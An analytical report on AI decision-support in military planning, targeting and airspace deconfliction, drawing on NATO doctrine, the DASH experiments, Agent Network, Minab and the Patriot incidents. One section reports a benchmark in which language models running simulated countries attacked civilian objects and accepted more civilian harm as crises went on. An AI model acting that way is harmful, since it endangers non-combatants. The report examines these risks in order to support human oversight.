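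The problems were also much smaller than planning a campaign. The planners might have to find a bomber's route to its target and the tankers, jammers and reconnaissance aircraft to support it, or move aircraft to other bases. Somebody had already decided that the bomber should attack and why. The experiment is therefore evidence that, given a well-defined problem and clean data, software can produce workable options much faster than people, and that its best version makes fewer technical mistakes. It provides little evidence about mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the problem is.

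Speed also creates a sorting problem. In DASH 2, each company produced roughly 300 solutions per problem. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the Air Force thought a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 90 of 300 solutions would be invalid, and even at 97 per cent about nine would be. No staff can read 300 plans in the time the software saves, so another program would have to choose which ones the commander sees. Its ranking rules would serve as the commander's selection criteria, so the commander ought to approve them.

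One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation for further work. Nguyen's description of the tools is more useful than the headline figure because it implies that someone who knows what is missing still has to finish the plan.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon is already building such tools into its commands. Its AI Acceleration Strategy dates from 12 January 2026, according to congressional testimony by Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer. The strategy includes seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader and monthly progress reports. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes one of them, Agent Network, as covering battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution". As described, the project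 could affect every step from initial guidance to final corrections.

The Department of War unveiled Agent Network on 25 June, MeriTalk reported. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Stanley's office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on command software from Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, and on technology from a newer firm, Lumbra, for coordinating agents.

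The Department of War says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The department also promises rigorous testing and oversight, but its announcement contains no test results. Stanley had already told Congress in May, citing the war with Iran, that the question for the broader programme was no longer whether AI-enabled warfighting works but how to extend it to more than three million users.

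The stated limit covers the choice of a target and the strike. The agents still have a large role before that, because they select which developments deserve attention and which responses to offer. In NATO's procedure, the staff may propose the commander's critical information requirements, which list what the commander most needs to know, but only the commander can approve them. An agent that scans every incoming report needs some equivalent list, whether an officer wrote it or the model learned it in training. A commander who has never seen that list can approve every option the agents present without knowing which reports they passed over.

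### Would the plans be lawful?

The Nellis figures measured whether plans could work, while a benchmark by Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested something closer to whether they would be acceptable. The benchmark put language models in charge of countries in a simulated crisis and let them choose military actions over several turns. It covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulations set in three regions.

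Two of the four measures counted how often the models attacked civilian objects and dual-use objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes. The other two recorded the average and maximum simulated casualty value, a score for how much harm to non-combatants a model would accept. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and a casualty score of 28.4, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes and a score of 17.6.

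Across the simulations, the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This is perhaps the most important result for planners, because a headquarters would rely on the model for days, and a test that asks it a single question would miss a tendency that appears only as a crisis develops.

Drinkall did not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave. The simulations used publicly available models, and the agents acted for whole countries without a staff, a legal adviser or a commander to stop them. All three models are now old, so the percentages should not be applied to their successors. The method is easier to reuse, because a force can run the same crisis on each new model and compare the results.

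Differences between models also affect direction. In NATO's sequence, the commander states how much risk to accept, and the staff plans within that limit. Drinkall concluded that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A new model can therefore change the commander's options, just as it could change what the borrowed drone squadron reported.

### What officers learn by planning

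A headquarters that receives a finished plan, even a feasible and lawful one, may lack the understanding that its staff used to gain by planning. NATO describes early design work as a free exchange of ideas in which specialists share their knowledge and reach a common understanding. It considers the real value of a wargame to be that it helps the commander and staff picture how the operation might unfold. For example, a supply officer who argued for a second road during planning knows what will run short if it floods, but an officer who only received the finished plan may not.

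War on the Rocks also argues that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a very different mental task from building it. Better models may make the review harder, because fluent reasoning can hide a weak assumption. An enemy could exploit this by feeding the software decoys and false signals, without altering it. A staff that has stopped planning by hand may also be unable to start again when the network fails.

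Supporters of the tools reply that they give people more time for judgement. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, told Henley that AI in the decision process could free time for "the human aspects of warfare". The argument has some merit. Much of staff work is collecting data and assembling briefings, and War on the Rocks cites a U.S. Army finding that commanders routinely leave those briefings without the knowledge they need. The human planners at Nellis built their own plans and about half of their options still failed, so making a plan by hand evidently does not guarantee that the planner understands its limits.

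But the reply assumes that headquarters will spend the saved time on thinking, while official aims favour speed. The Department of War promotes Agent Network as a way to shorten the time between spotting a development and acting on it. NATO tells commanders to deal as quickly as possible with any step or feedback loop that slows planning. If software saves 18 minutes and the force attacks 18 minutes sooner, headquarters has no more time for judgement than before.

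A commander could prevent this by reserving some of the saved time, as the one-third rule reserves time for subordinates. NATO already recommends red teams, which attack the logic of a plan, and outside dissenters, who question what a close-knit staff takes for granted. They would have more to do in a headquarters that received ready-made plans. Officers probably lose little when software calculates fuel and routes, but a great deal when it takes over mission analysis or the wargame, where they decide what they are trying to achieve and find out how the enemy might stop them.

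There is little evidence on either side. Henley reports that operators trusted the software more as the experiment went on, but not whether they could explain its plans or repair them. That would be fairly easy to test. One staff could build a plan while another received a finished one. The organisers could then cut the network, move the enemy and see which staff adapted better. A proposal in War on the Rocks would have the Pentagon set aside one headquarters to try out smaller, AI-enabled staffs, and that trial could include this comparison.

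## Prioritisation and the targeting process

An approved plan usually contains only categories of target, such as bridges or air defences. A headquarters still has to choose specific objects and people, rank them, match each to a weapon or some other means, and check the result after the attack. This process is called targeting, and it involves a great deal of prioritisation because a force nearly always has more possible targets than aircraft, missiles or analysts.

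### From an objective to a strike

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a six-phase targeting cycle. In the first phase, the joint commander states what the attacks should achieve and identifies the relevant target sets from those approved by the North Atlantic Council. If the aim is to keep an armoured column on the east bank of a river, one relevant set might be bridges and crossing equipment.

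The second phase is target development. Analysts study how the enemy's forces work as a system and trace each capability to the objects that sustain it. The column's ability to cross without a bridge might depend on an engineer battalion, the battalion on a pontoon depot, and the depot on one crane. For each object, analysts record at least what it is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. Intelligence officers check this material for accuracy. Operations officers then lead validation, which tests whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible.

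In the third phase, specialists work out how to affect the target. They might propose bombing the crane or jamming the depot's radios. They also estimate the harm to civilians and draft a ranking of the targets. In the fourth phase, the commander approves the ranking and assigns the targets to the land, sea and air components, which plan and carry out the missions in the fifth phase. In the sixth, the staff assesses whether the bomb hit, whether the depot has stopped working and whether the column is stuck. It then recommends another attack or takes the target off the list.

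NATO warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack. Any engagement first requires a legal assessment. NATO also requires formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially in the second and fourth phases.

### The lists and the board

Targets move between several lists during the cycle.

| List | What is on it | What it means for the force |
|---|---|---|
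| Candidate target list | Entities that analysts are still developing | Nobody has validated them yet |
| Joint target list | Validated targets | The staff may nominate them for attack |
| Restricted target list | Valid targets with special limits | Forces must respect the limits until someone with authority lifts them |
| No-strike list | Entities that law or policy protects | Forces must leave them alone unless they lose that protection |
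| Joint prioritised target list | Targets the joint commander has approved and ranked | The components have an order to attack them |
| Prioritised target lists | Each component's share of the joint list | The component plans its missions from it |

A bridge that refugees use during the day might go on the restricted list, with a rule that forces may attack it only at night. The entry has to state how long the restriction lasts and who may lift it. A working hospital goes on the no-strike list.

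The components compete for places on the prioritised list. The land commander may want the pontoon depot destroyed first, while the air commander wants to start with the radars that threaten the bombers. A targeting staff combines their nominations, removes clashes and sends a draft to the Joint Targeting Coordination Board for review and approval, and the joint commander gives final approval. A component may then have to attack targets that another component nominated, so the air force could have to use its best bombs on the army's depot. In the American system, a team in the air operations centre typically builds the draft, which lets airmen influence the order early.

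The allies do not agree on every rule behind the lists. Under NATO's text, commanders are to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. The difference would matter to anyone configuring targeting software. If a program gives a 55 per cent probability that a warehouse holds ammunition, two allies could need different thresholds for passing it on.

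### Who estimates the harm and who approves the attack

A collateral damage estimate approximates the unintended casualties and destruction an attack may cause. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. Certified analysts consider where the target is and how close it is to civilian objects, then model how a different weapon, method of attack or time of day would change the result. If the depot stands beside a market, they might recommend a smaller bomb and an attack at 3 a.m. Countries often don't share detailed data on their own weapons, so a multinational staff may not be able to run every estimate itself.

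The estimate assigns an attack to a level of expected damage. Even within an approved level, the commander must decide whether the attack is proportionate, that is, whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program that calculates blast effects can help produce the estimate, but proportionality also requires a judgement about what the target is worth, which NATO leaves to the commander.

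Target engagement authority is the authority to approve an attack. The operation plan specifies who holds it. If the plan allows, a commander may delegate it further after considering the type of target, the risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage.

According to War on the Rocks, under British targeting doctrine the legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser advises on whether it should. A lawful attack may still wreck ceasefire talks or split a coalition.

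### Targets that appear during the operation

The full cycle suits deliberate targeting, in which the staff knows about a target early enough to plan the attack. The staff may schedule the attack for a particular time or keep it on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the staff finds, or decides to attack, too late to include in that planning, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these targets have already been partly developed, while others are unexpected.

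For dynamic targets, forces use a shorter cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone's operators find a convoy carrying pontoons towards the river. They fix its position and identity, and track it as it moves. In the "target" step, the headquarters chooses a weapon, checks the attack's legality, the likely collateral damage and the risk to its own troops, and obtains authority to attack. An aircraft then engages the convoy, and someone assesses the damage.

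Dynamic targeting involves much the same checks as the longer cycle, but the staff may have only minutes for them. NATO accepts that attacking time-sensitive targets, which the joint commander has singled out for a rapid response, may require taking more risk. Dynamic targeting is an obvious place to introduce software because the pressure to save time is greatest there.

### An F-16 mission in bad weather

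In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the researcher Merel Ekelhof follows a routine mission through these steps. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use satellite navigation to steer to a set of coordinates. It is night, with thick cloud and heavy rain.

The pilot receives a target package before take-off. It describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended number and type of bombs, and the weather forecast. It also contains a collateral damage estimate, which is low if the crew takes the prescribed precautions. Intelligence officers, legal advisers and the commander have already examined and approved the target.

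The pilot therefore finds the target mostly by navigating to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. In the "fix" step a pilot might normally confirm the target by eye or with sensors, but the weather makes this unrealistic. Tracking takes little effort because buildings do not move. In the "target" step the pilot mostly loads coordinates and settings for the bomb's impact, and may have done this on the ground. Since the expected collateral damage is low, tactical command may let the pilot release the bombs without asking again in flight.

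The aircraft's computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot may not see the results, and the damage assessment may have to come from other sources. The pilot does not gather intelligence on the compound or analyse the legality of the strike. The pilot has to trust the people who approved the target, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system.

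Ekelhof drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, but the mission is a constructed example, and the pilot has unusually little to judge because of the weather and the fixed target. In a dynamic mission, the pilot may play a very different part in keeping the attack lawful, although the briefing may contain so little that the pilot does not know what kind of target it is. The example still shows that the person who releases the weapon may be unable to check the most important facts, even in an ordinary attack without AI. If the description of the compound is wrong, someone has to notice before take-off. Ekelhof concluded that control over an attack is distributed among many people.

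### An old entry on the list

Such an error appears to have led to the 2026 American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) drew on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The school stood within a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources mentioned the school, but analysts either missed this information or failed to add it to the database.

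People normally review such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they compare a current image only with an outdated description, they have little reason to object. NATO's concept of positive identification helps explain the failure because it requires reasonable certainty about both a target's location and its function. The location could be accurate to the metre even though the function had changed.

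Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can compare images in detail and search far more records than people can. That is a fair argument for using software to re-examine old targets. But someone has to give it that task, and according to the same account, the military designed its targeting AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

### Software that finds, scores and ranks

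*US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that Captain Timothy Hawkins, a U.S. Central Command spokesman, described AI during the war with Iran as a tool for initial data screening that left analysts free for higher-level analysis and verification. Other systems also recommend what to do about a target. The ICRC gives the example of a program that reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends striking it with long-range artillery.

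A recommendation like this combines several steps that NATO's cycle separates. Identifying the tank belongs to target development, and choosing artillery belongs to capabilities analysis. If "best course of action" also means that the tank should take priority over other targets, the program has done some of the ranking as well. Under the older procedure, different people would have handled these steps and could have objected at each one. In comments on its report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC warns that combining steps in this way can leave a person able only to accept or reject the whole proposal.

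The ranking depends on weights that a person chooses or a model learns. Suppose a program gives a bridge 9 points for importance and 4 for urgency, and a mobile missile launcher 6 for importance and 9 for urgency. If importance counts for 70 per cent of the total, the bridge ranks first, by 7.5 to 6.9. If the two count equally, the launcher ranks first, by 7.5 to 6.5. When only one flight of bombers is available, the weights determine which target the force attacks and which bystanders it puts in danger.

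NATO defines the joint prioritised target list as a formal order to engage the targets on it, so ranking targets is more than preparation for a decision to use force. Once the commander has approved the list, an object's place on it helps determine whether it is bombed, surveyed by a reconnaissance flight or left alone. The order also matters before approval, because a busy staff examines the top of a draft more closely than the bottom. War on the Rocks uses the term "triage trap" for this problem, in which the software influences which options a commander ever sees.

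A commander can remove a bad entry near the top of a target list, but is unlikely to notice when the program has ranked a better target, or one with fewer civilians nearby, too low to appear. The commander should approve the ranking rules, as with software that sorts plans, and should also check a sample of the entries below the cutoff.

### Minutes for each nomination

The Maven Smart System, an American targeting and command platform, could process around 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models, and 5,000 afterwards, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, as summarised in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These figures describe the system's capacity, not the number of targets that people approved or attacked.

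Such an increase could reduce the time available to review each nomination. Suppose a headquarters keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes thirty people working eight-hour shifts. This provides 10 × 1,440 = 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If the software produces 1,000 nominations a day, the reviewers can spend 14.4 minutes on each. At 5,000, they have 2.88 minutes. Requiring two people to check every nomination separately would halve both figures. To restore 14.4 minutes at the higher volume with one reviewer per nomination, the headquarters would need fifty desks and 150 people.

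War on the Rocks calculated a shorter time, about 86 seconds per strike, if one person has to approve 1,000 strikes in turn in a day. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, but the average does not show how long they considered each one. Fixed targets may have passed through development and legal review years earlier, as the Minab compound apparently did. The average therefore probably overstates the time pressure on old targets and understates it for new ones, which most need a careful look.

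### How many errors survive

Less time for review matters because the software will sometimes be wrong. The number of wrong nominations that survive a day's review is

N × e × (1 − c),

where N is the number of nominations, e the share that are wrong and c the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch. The rates in the following table are hypothetical and do not describe any real system.

| Nominations a day | Wrong nominations | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong nominations that survive |
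|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5%, or 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 5%, or 250 | 80% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 5%, or 250 | 50% | 125 |
| 5,000 | 2%, or 100 | 50% | 50 |

If the software wrongly nominates 5 per cent of targets and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, raising nominations from 1,000 to 5,000 increases the number of surviving errors from 10 to 50. If the rush also reduces the catch rate to 50 per cent, 125 errors survive, 12.5 times the original number. Reducing the software's error rate to 2 per cent would still leave 50. To return to 10 with hurried reviewers, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4 per cent, or 20 errors in 5,000 nominations.

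A surviving error does not necessarily lead to an attack. The specialists who choose weapons may catch it, the board may reject the target, or the force may have no bomb available. But the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that the catch rate depends on how hard reviewers work. If all ten reviewers consult the same outdated database, they will miss the same errors however long they look.

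### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, especially when it matches what the user already expects. Because of this bias, the share of the software's errors that reviewers catch depends partly on psychology. A reviewer who has seen the software get 95 nominations right may only glance at the next one, and this habit will seem more reasonable the better the software is.

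GZERO Media reported Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

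A near miss during the war with Iran shows how people can rely on a machine's output without knowing it. According to a CNN investigation relayed by the Slovenian outlet 24ur, an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reports on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified ones and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. American forces planned to intercept the ship and had aircraft and a boarding party ready before officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

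Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, used the incident to argue that a human in the loop offers limited protection. The incident also shows that human checks can work, since officials stopped the operation. But they stopped it only just before it was due to begin, and the familiar format had hidden the fact that should have prompted an earlier check.

These accounts make automation bias in targeting plausible, but they are anecdotes. They do not show how often reviewers accept a wrong nomination or how much worse they do with three minutes than with fourteen.

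### Confirmation bias and the black pickup

Confirmation bias starts with the user, who tends to seek out and give weight to evidence for what they already believe. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI whom U.S. Central Command (2023) hired as its first AI adviser, has described how software could make this bias worse. In his scenario, a soldier suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be linked to military activity. The soldier asks an AI system for supporting evidence, and within seconds it finds 15,000 items that appear to confirm the hunch, but the house may still be the wrong target.

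The scenario comes second-hand from a Persian-language article by Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in discrediting American targeting. According to the article, the scenario comes from an interview published on the night of the American elections. The article also cites an October interview with Federal News Network, in which Moore argued that AI's speed should create more time for human judgement and that people should be able to check the chain of evidence. The reasoning is sound regardless of the outlet's motives.

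The warning applies even if the system invents nothing and does exactly what the user asked, which was to collect supporting items and leave out the rest. Many of the 15,000 items may also come from a single original report, so their number is a poor measure of how many independent sources agree.

The pile is weak evidence that the house is military. An item supports the hunch only if it is more likely to turn up when the house is military than when it is not, and in a large enough database, a search for anything that fits will almost always find something either way. If the soldier was right to put the chance that the house is military at 5 per cent before the search, and the search would have produced a similar pile in either case, the chance is still about 5 per cent afterwards. The file looks impressive, however, and reading it at one item per second would take more than four hours, so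 a reviewer with under three minutes will probably look at its size and move on. A ranking program that gives points for the quantity of evidence would make the problem worse by moving the house up the list.

The obvious remedy is to make the software also search for evidence against choosing the target, and trace each item to its source. An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a permanent red team that tests every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The ICRC recommends designs that let users check an output against another source and give them time to deliberate. Supporters of decision-support systems argue that wider and faster analysis can itself help a force spare civilians. This is possible, but Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians.

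War on the Rocks concedes that questioning the machine can use up the time it saved. A headquarters that insists on this questioning may therefore have to limit how many target nominations it accepts. If a proper check takes thirty minutes, ten reviewers working around the clock can handle 480 nominations a day, even if the software can produce 5,000.

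## Synchronisation and deconfliction

Once a headquarters has ranked its targets, several forces may attack them through the same airspace. The headquarters has to synchronise and deconflict their actions, and these aims can conflict. For example, sending a bomber an hour after friendly guns stop firing keeps it clear of their shells, but by then the enemy's air defences may have recovered from the shelling.

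### Managing the engagement space

NATO's AJP-3 calls this work engagement space management. Suppose a force plans to jam enemy radar while its bombers attack a bridge and a reconnaissance drone watches. To coordinate, the staff bring the plans together and find that the jamming would protect the bombers but might also cut the drone's radio link. To deconflict, they might then move the drone to a frequency that the jammer does not affect. If no such frequency exists, they can synchronise the two by having the drone take its pictures at 05:00 and the jammer start at 05:10. If the commander needs live pictures during the attack, the drone and the jammer are needed at the same time, and the commander has to give one of them priority.

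Commanders decide how much of this management an operation needs. Units in separate areas may need very little, so dividing the map is a basic tool. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe defines a joint operations area, and the task force commander assigns parts of it to subordinates. These areas should not overlap or extend beyond what the force inside them can influence. Ten units in one area form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other. If the units are split evenly between two areas, only 20 pairs share an area, though units near the boundary still have to coordinate across it.

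Moving a boundary can let a force exploit an opening, but NATO warns that changing boundaries too often causes confusion and increases the risk of friendly fire. Before moving one, commanders should consider how quickly and reliably they can tell everyone affected. This warning is more important when software is used, because it can redraw a boundary faster than an officer can read the new coordinates over the radio.

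### Airspace control and identification

NATO's *AJP-3.3.5*, the alliance's publication on airspace control, makes one officer, the airspace control authority, responsible for the airspace system in a joint operations area. The same person normally commands the air component and air defence. The authority issues airspace control orders, which reserve airspace for particular users at particular times. The authority cannot veto another component's operation. If the authority and a component commander cannot agree, the joint commander decides.

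Under positive control, controllers track each aircraft by radar, identify it and direct it by radio or data link. Under procedural control, airspace users keep to the volumes, heights and times they were given in advance. A restricted operating zone, for example, reserves a block of air for one user and limits everyone else's access. Positive control carries the least risk, but it needs a lot of people and equipment, and an enemy can jam or hack it. Procedural control uses the air less flexibly but is harder to disrupt. NATO often combines the two, and requires procedures for switching to procedural control when positive control fails. Cruise missiles need procedural control from the start because radars have trouble tracking them.

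Both methods depend on combat identification, which means telling friend from enemy. A friendly aircraft can identify itself by using a transponder to answer a coded radio query from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, or by reporting over a data link. If it does neither, sensors may recognise its shape, sound or emissions. Controllers can also judge it by its behaviour, since an aircraft on a published route at the published height is probably friendly. However, transponders can fail, and an enemy who learns the published routes can fly them.

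Data links combine many radars' observations into a shared picture. But NATO cautions that national security rules and uneven modernisation can keep some coalition members off a link, and that countries may apply different criteria for identifying an aircraft. Two allied headquarters may therefore label the same aircraft differently.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

These arrangements have to fit the headquarters' daily routine. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), the joint coordination board looks roughly three to ten days ahead. It issues an order that includes a synchronisation matrix showing which force supports which. The air component then turns the joint commander's guidance into tasks, matches weapons to targets, allocates aircraft and writes an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours of flying.

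NATO refers to a 72-hour cycle, which leaves about 48 hours for planning before the 24 hours of execution. Several orders are in progress at once, so on a Wednesday, crews fly that day's missions while planners finish Thursday's order and begin Friday's. The staff may continue to assess the results for days or weeks.

The plan can change during the three-day cycle, although the cycle is far slower than the software in the Nellis experiments, which produced courses of action in under a minute. The air headquarters can redirect aircraft before take-off or in flight, and its commander may delegate this power to controllers on the ground, at sea or in the air, who must report every change. The airspace control authority can likewise let others coordinate urgent airspace changes before the formal order is updated. The main limit on changes during the day is how fast the people affected can learn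 about them.

NATO typically leaves unmanned aircraft weighing under 150 kg off the tasking order unless their planned height conflicts with other flights. It also notes that unmanned aircraft lack the last safeguard of crewed aircraft, a pilot who can see and avoid other aircraft.

### Artillery, jets and drones over one bridge

Suppose eight autonomous drones, an artillery battery and two jets need the same airspace around a bridge at dawn. The drones have to find the anti-aircraft guns protecting the bridge, the artillery has to suppress them, and the jets have to bomb the bridge before the gunners recover. The airspace control order reserves a box around the bridge, from the ground to 1,000 metres, for the drones until 05:15. It also reserves a second box for them that starts three kilometres north of the shells' path and the jets' route.

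| Time | Drones | Artillery | Jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | Search near the bridge and report the guns' positions | Holds fire | Wait 20 km to the west |
| 05:15 | Fly to the northern box | Holds fire | Wait |
| 05:20 | Stay in the northern box | Shells the guns | Wait |
| 05:25 | Stay in the northern box | Stops firing and reports it | Prepare to attack |
| 05:27 | Stay in the northern box | Holds fire | Cross at 3,000 metres, bomb the bridge and leave |
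| 05:35 | Return and photograph the damage | Holds fire | Fly home |

The boxes and time windows keep the drones, artillery and jets apart. In a sample risk table, NATO suggests at least one kilometre between a drone and the path of a shell, two kilometres between an aeroplane and a shell, and two kilometres sideways and one vertically between crewed and unmanned aircraft. The plan meets all of these distances. The order of events also lets the drones find targets for the artillery and the artillery protect the jets.

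Suppose the drones' operator loses the link to them at 05:14, just before telling them to move. If planners have programmed them to respond to a lost link by circling for ten minutes while they try to reconnect, they will still be over the bridge when the shells arrive. If planners have programmed them to leave at 05:15 unless ordered otherwise, they will be safely in the northern box by 05:20. The operator might still be unable to confirm that they are there, because small drones do not always show up clearly on radar.

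If the drones circle and the artillery waits for them to leave, the shelling cannot start until 05:29, and the jets cannot cross until 05:36, nine minutes late. If the jets have fuel for only five more minutes of waiting, the commander must cancel the attack, send them past intact guns or fire through the drones' airspace. NATO allows commanders to accept more risk from artillery to drones than to crewed aircraft. In its sample table, an army commander who owns the drones may approve the shelling. If another component owns them, the commander must consult that component. The table would permit shelling this close to the jets only to help troops in contact with the enemy.

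### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot missile system had to stop ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But in two other engagements they shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. Friendly fire therefore made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

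On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the board of inquiry found that the programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

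The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They could see the missile symbol on their display and query the aircraft's IFF, but it did not respond. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

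The Tornado crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. There was a procedure for flying with a failed IFF, but they did not know that theirs had failed. U.S. Central Command concluded that the failed transponder led to the misidentification and that the Patriot crew fired in perceived self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed more causes, and its list is more useful to designers because some transponders will always fail.

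The other aircraft was a U.S. Navy F/A-18, which Patriot missiles shot down near Karbala on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also identified it as a missile. The agreement made operators at all three sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Better communications might have saved the Tornado, but here communication between the sites reinforced an error. A second report is a weak check on the first if both come from the same kind of system and share its faults.

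The British board recommended research into IFF failures and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The senior officer who reviewed its work also recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed badly in training exercises before the war and which NATO has since replaced with a newer one. It also called for safe return corridors, a better shared air picture and more operator control over Patriot's major actions.

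Automatic operation made sense against a heavy missile attack, but during the campaign Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook just one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile would raise about ten false alarms over that many sorties, so more than half of its alarms would be false even if it detected all nine missiles.

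Operator control alone would not have been enough. People decided to fire in both incidents, but they lacked the information or the time to find the mistake. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

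### What swarm trials have tested

Patriot's computer applied fixed criteria to one track at a time. In a drone swarm, software also coordinates the drones' movements, and an operator gives the group an overall task. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced in September 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones. The project tested two companies' systems on representative battlefield tasks, and the army plans more trials through 2027. The French company Thales is also flying a system meant to let one operator control a swarm, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

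These trials mainly concern coordination within a swarm, but a joint headquarters also has to coordinate the swarm with other forces. *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye* (Singsit, 2026) reports initial flights in a programme to improve coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire demonstration in November that used a wider mix of forces, combining coordinated drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems.

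Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, reported that personnel in a U.S. Navy test wrote a plan for what an MQ-20 drone should do and when, then sent it to the aircraft, which carried it out. This fits existing synchronisation well because the headquarters knows the timetable in advance. A Swedish drone with more freedom chose and struck its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn, according to Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Such a map can work like a restricted operating zone if the drone reliably stays inside it and other forces know where it is.

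### When plans change faster than people can follow

Automated battle management software assigns aircraft, sensors and weapons to tasks during a fight. If it can produce a new plan every minute, it may replace a plan before an artillery battery has acknowledged it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers one kilometre in 36 seconds, so a position report that old could be wrong by one kilometre, the full separation between a drone and a shell in NATO's sample table.

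Human commanders can already change plans faster than other units can follow. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. The Navy's investigation, reported in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that commanders had switched strike jets to air defence after the Houthis, the Yemeni movement they were fighting, responded sooner than expected. The switch surprised the cruiser's captain. The crew later believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and labelled the two jets "unknown".

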